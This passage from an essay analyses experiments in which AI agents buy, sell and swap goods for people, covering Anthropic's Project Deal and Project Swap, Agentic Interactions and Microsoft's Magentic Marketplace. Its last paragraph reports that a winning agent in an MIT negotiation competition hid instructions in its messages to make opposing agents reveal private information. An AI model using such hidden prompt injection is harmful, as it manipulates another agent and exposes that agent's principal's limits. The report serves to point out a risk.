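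Anthropic ran four copies of this market with the same people. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People honored the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets. In that market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

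Since many items sold in more than one copy of the market, Anthropic could compare the models without knowing what anything was worth. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. If the bicycle is worth c to its owner, her gains differ by

(65 − c) − (38 − c) = 27

whatever c is. The unknown value drops out, much as the shape of U did in Smith's derivation.

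The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the models were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Sale price, 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
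| Sale price, all four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, all four markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Principal's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, which compares prices for the same item, so much of it probably comes from differences in which goods were sold. Even the table's figures may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed deals and, as Anthropic points out, Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

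In one example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The Opus agent's opening price resembles o3's high opening prices in the tournament with second-hand goods.

These price differences only move money from one person to another. The two extra deals per person would add to the total surplus if both sides gained from them, but a count of deals can't show whether they did. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, apparently having learned what he liked but not that he had one. A second snowboard is usually worth much less to its buyer than the first, though Anthropic took the purchase as a sign of how well Claude had guessed his tastes.

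### Did people notice that they had the weaker agent?

Anthropic showed the participants the results of all four markets and surveyed them before revealing which one was real. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 is the neutral midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what their Opus agent bought and sold, and 11 preferred what their Haiku agent did.

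Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent got worse deals and didn't seem to notice, and warns that the same could happen in real markets. The survey is too small to establish that they didn't notice. With 28 people, the difference would have been significant only if at least 20 preferred the Opus results, so the test could easily have missed a real preference.

The 11 people may also have been right. Someone who badly wanted a desk lamp may prefer the market in which she got one, even if her agent paid $3 too much for it. When values are homegrown, a person's own ranking of the outcomes is closer than prices are to what economists want to measure, though much noisier. Anthropic's warning is still partly valid, because a customer in a real market would have no second set of results to compare with her agent's deals.

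### Scoring a swap of books

*Project Deal* could not separate poor bargaining from poor knowledge of the person an agent represented. Anthropic designed a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each person chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, and an agent then swapped books on their behalf. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports 201 participants.

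The participants also ranked ten books themselves. These rankings let Anthropic score the agents against what people wanted. An invented example with three people shows how the two kinds of loss differ. In it, a person's favourite book scores 2, the second 1 and the last 0.

| | Brought | Real order of preference | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | memoir | thriller, memoir, history | thriller, memoir, history |
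| Ben | thriller | history, memoir, thriller | memoir, history, thriller |
| Cal | history | memoir, history, thriller | history, memoir, thriller |

The total score is 2 if nobody trades and 6, the maximum, if everyone gets their favourite. Ann's and Ben's agents swap the memoir for the thriller, which raises the total to 4. All three agents then stop, because each has the book it estimates to be its person's favourite. They have traded perfectly by their own estimates, so the missing 2 points are due entirely to poor information. If Ann's and Ben's agents had failed to agree on their swap, the total would have stayed at 2, and the further loss of 2 points would have been due to poor trading.

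Anthropic found that its book market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they traded for, and that they traded well on what they did know. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents in the example got 7 of 9 pairs right, or 78 per cent, and still missed half of the possible gain.

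An agent probably agrees with its principal more often about two books that are far apart in her ranking, and mixing up her seventh and eighth choices hardly matters. Still, when an agent with this level of agreement trades away one book of a typical pair for the other, its principal would rather have kept the first about four times in ten.

A ranking doesn't show whether someone loves her first choice and is indifferent to the other nine, or likes all ten about equally. Without money, there is also no common scale for comparing one reader's gain with another's. So the experimenter has to decide how many points each rank is worth before calculating a best outcome.

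### How much do people's instructions matter?

Some volunteers in *Project Deal* asked their agents to be friendly because they would be dealing with colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard and open with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimated an effect of about $1, which was not significant.

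This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Tough instructions raised the price buyers paid by an estimated $0.56 (p = 0.778), which implies a 95 per cent interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The data therefore can't rule out that a tough instruction saved buyers more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus. The adjustment for asking prices is also debatable, because naming a high price is one way of telling an agent to be tough. But people with more valuable things would also name higher prices, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the volunteers chose their own instructions.

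*Project Swap* avoids this problem because Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. It again found that the model made more difference than the instructions. According to Clubic, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and the other half to make sure everyone went home with a book. These cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions did affect behavior. But ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, whereas Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents.

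Both figures use Claude's ranking of the books, not the principal's, so they measure how well an agent got what it had concluded its principal wanted. Some of the advantage would disappear if the principal did the scoring. Agents swapping whole books also have little room to bargain hard, because they can't hold out for another fifty cents. The instruction might matter more in a market with prices.

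Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions*. In their experimental marketplace, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, which then negotiated with one another. Outcomes varied at least as much as they did when people negotiated with each other in the same setting.

They then matched each agent with different opponents to see whether its results depended on who designed it, and found that they did. *Agentic Interactions* concludes that who designs an agent matters as much as the information or code that agents share, and often more. Some people are better at getting an agent to pursue what they want. The abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted as *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls this skill "machine fluency" and reports that people's individual characteristics predict it. In the lamp example, a fluent principal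 brings w closer to v.

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with this one. The two experiments differ in who wrote the prompt. In *Project Deal*, Claude asked everyone similar questions and the answers went into a custom prompt, which probably removed much of the difference between skilled and unskilled writers. Anthropic also tested only whether people had asked for aggressive bargaining. People can instruct an agent well in many other ways, such as stating a clear limit or explaining which of two purchases matters more. If the interviews explain the different results, they could protect people who write poor prompts, but every agent would then depend on how well the model interviews.

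The findings of Imas and colleagues also qualify the worry that a market of identical models amounts to a single trader, because copies of a model can get quite different results when different people instruct them. The copies may still share habits, though. If every buyer raises its bid one cent at a time, some can do much better than others because their principals set different limits.

### Who found it, and in whose interest?

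Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff in both office experiments, and it has a commercial interest in the finding that its larger model gets better deals. The volunteers were willing to let software sell their things, and they knew they would meet the buyers at work. Claude conducted the interviews and classified which instructions were aggressive.

*Project Deal* assigned models at random, which guards well against some of these problems. A volunteer's enthusiasm for Claude can't explain why her agent got more for the same item when it happened to be Opus. Random assignment doesn't show how strangers with ordinary interests would fare, or how agents built on other companies' models would. In the laboratory, a model's strength predicted its bargaining results within one developer's family but was a poor guide across companies, and *Project Deal* compared models from only one developer.

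### When agents have to find a seller first

A shopping agent first has to find out who sells what, whereas every trader in the laboratory auctions could see the market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole process, from search to payment, in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent businesses. For example, an assistant whose customer wants empanadas and free parking searches for Mexican restaurants, asks about their menus and parking, receives order proposals and pays for one of them. At the start, the assistant doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

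The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each customer wants and can calculate the best possible outcome. This brings back the advantage of induced values, but no real person's homegrown preferences are involved. The study dates from October 2025, so the models it calls "frontier" are at least a year old.

Those models came close to the best possible outcome only under ideal search conditions, and their results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also had a strong bias towards the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

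To see what such a bias can cost, suppose each proposal is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $12 to the customer, after paying. The first proposal is worth $6 on average. The best of n proposals is worth

12n / (n + 1)

on average, or $9 with three proposals and $11 with eleven. An agent that always takes the first one therefore gives up $3 in the small market and $5 in the larger one. The bias may be one reason why results got worse with scale, although a larger market is also harder to search.

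Taking the first good offer can be sensible if looking further takes a lot of time or effort, or if the offer might disappear. Both concerns are small for an agent that can send another message in seconds. The bias toward first offers also affects businesses' incentives, since a restaurant could win more orders by answering half a second faster than by improving its food.

The order of the options also swayed models that chose between portfolios. GPT-5.4's agents in Smith's market had the opposite fault and were too slow to accept a good offer. The models and instructions differed, but so did the task. The trading prompt told a buyer to get the lowest possible price, while the customer wanted empanadas and parking, and a proposal that includes both looks like a finished answer to that request.

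### What these markets leave untested

The laboratory finding best supported by real trade is that stronger models do better than weaker ones from the same family. Most of the other findings have not been tested in a comparable way, so for them Smith's parallelism, the principle that laboratory results carry over to real markets, remains an assumption.

Office markets are badly suited to testing whether prices reach the competitive level. In *Project Deal*, one agent paid $3 for a bag of 19 ping-pong balls because its principal had told it to buy itself a gift. Supply and demand don't predict a single price for that bag. A better test would involve many owners of the same thing, such as tickets for one concert.

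Missed trades are just as hard to judge. Most of the 500-odd items in *Project Deal* went unsold. Perhaps nobody wanted them, or perhaps the agents failed to find willing buyers or held out too long. To tell which, the experimenter would need to know what each item was worth to everyone in the market. The limits people stated in their interviews would provide some of this information, if they were honest.

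The office markets also show little about collusion, because sellers with different goods gain little by agreeing on prices and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The agents dealt only with other agents, so the experiments don't show how well Claude would bargain with a person. In IBM's earlier experiments, mixing people and trading programs produced results that differed from what markets of only people or only programs had suggested.

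How much control people keep may also matter. Participants in *Project Deal* could not approve or reject a deal before their agent closed it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiation, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how a user's presence changes an agent's bargaining. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about when an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust the other side's agent. One idea under consideration is a signed document that sets out what the agent may do.

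Trusting an agent to negotiate is risky because a real opponent can attack the agent itself. Clubic also describes an analysis by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, which covered more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in an MIT competition. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that got its opponent to reveal private information. Giving each agent a separate prompt is therefore not enough to keep its principal's limit private.
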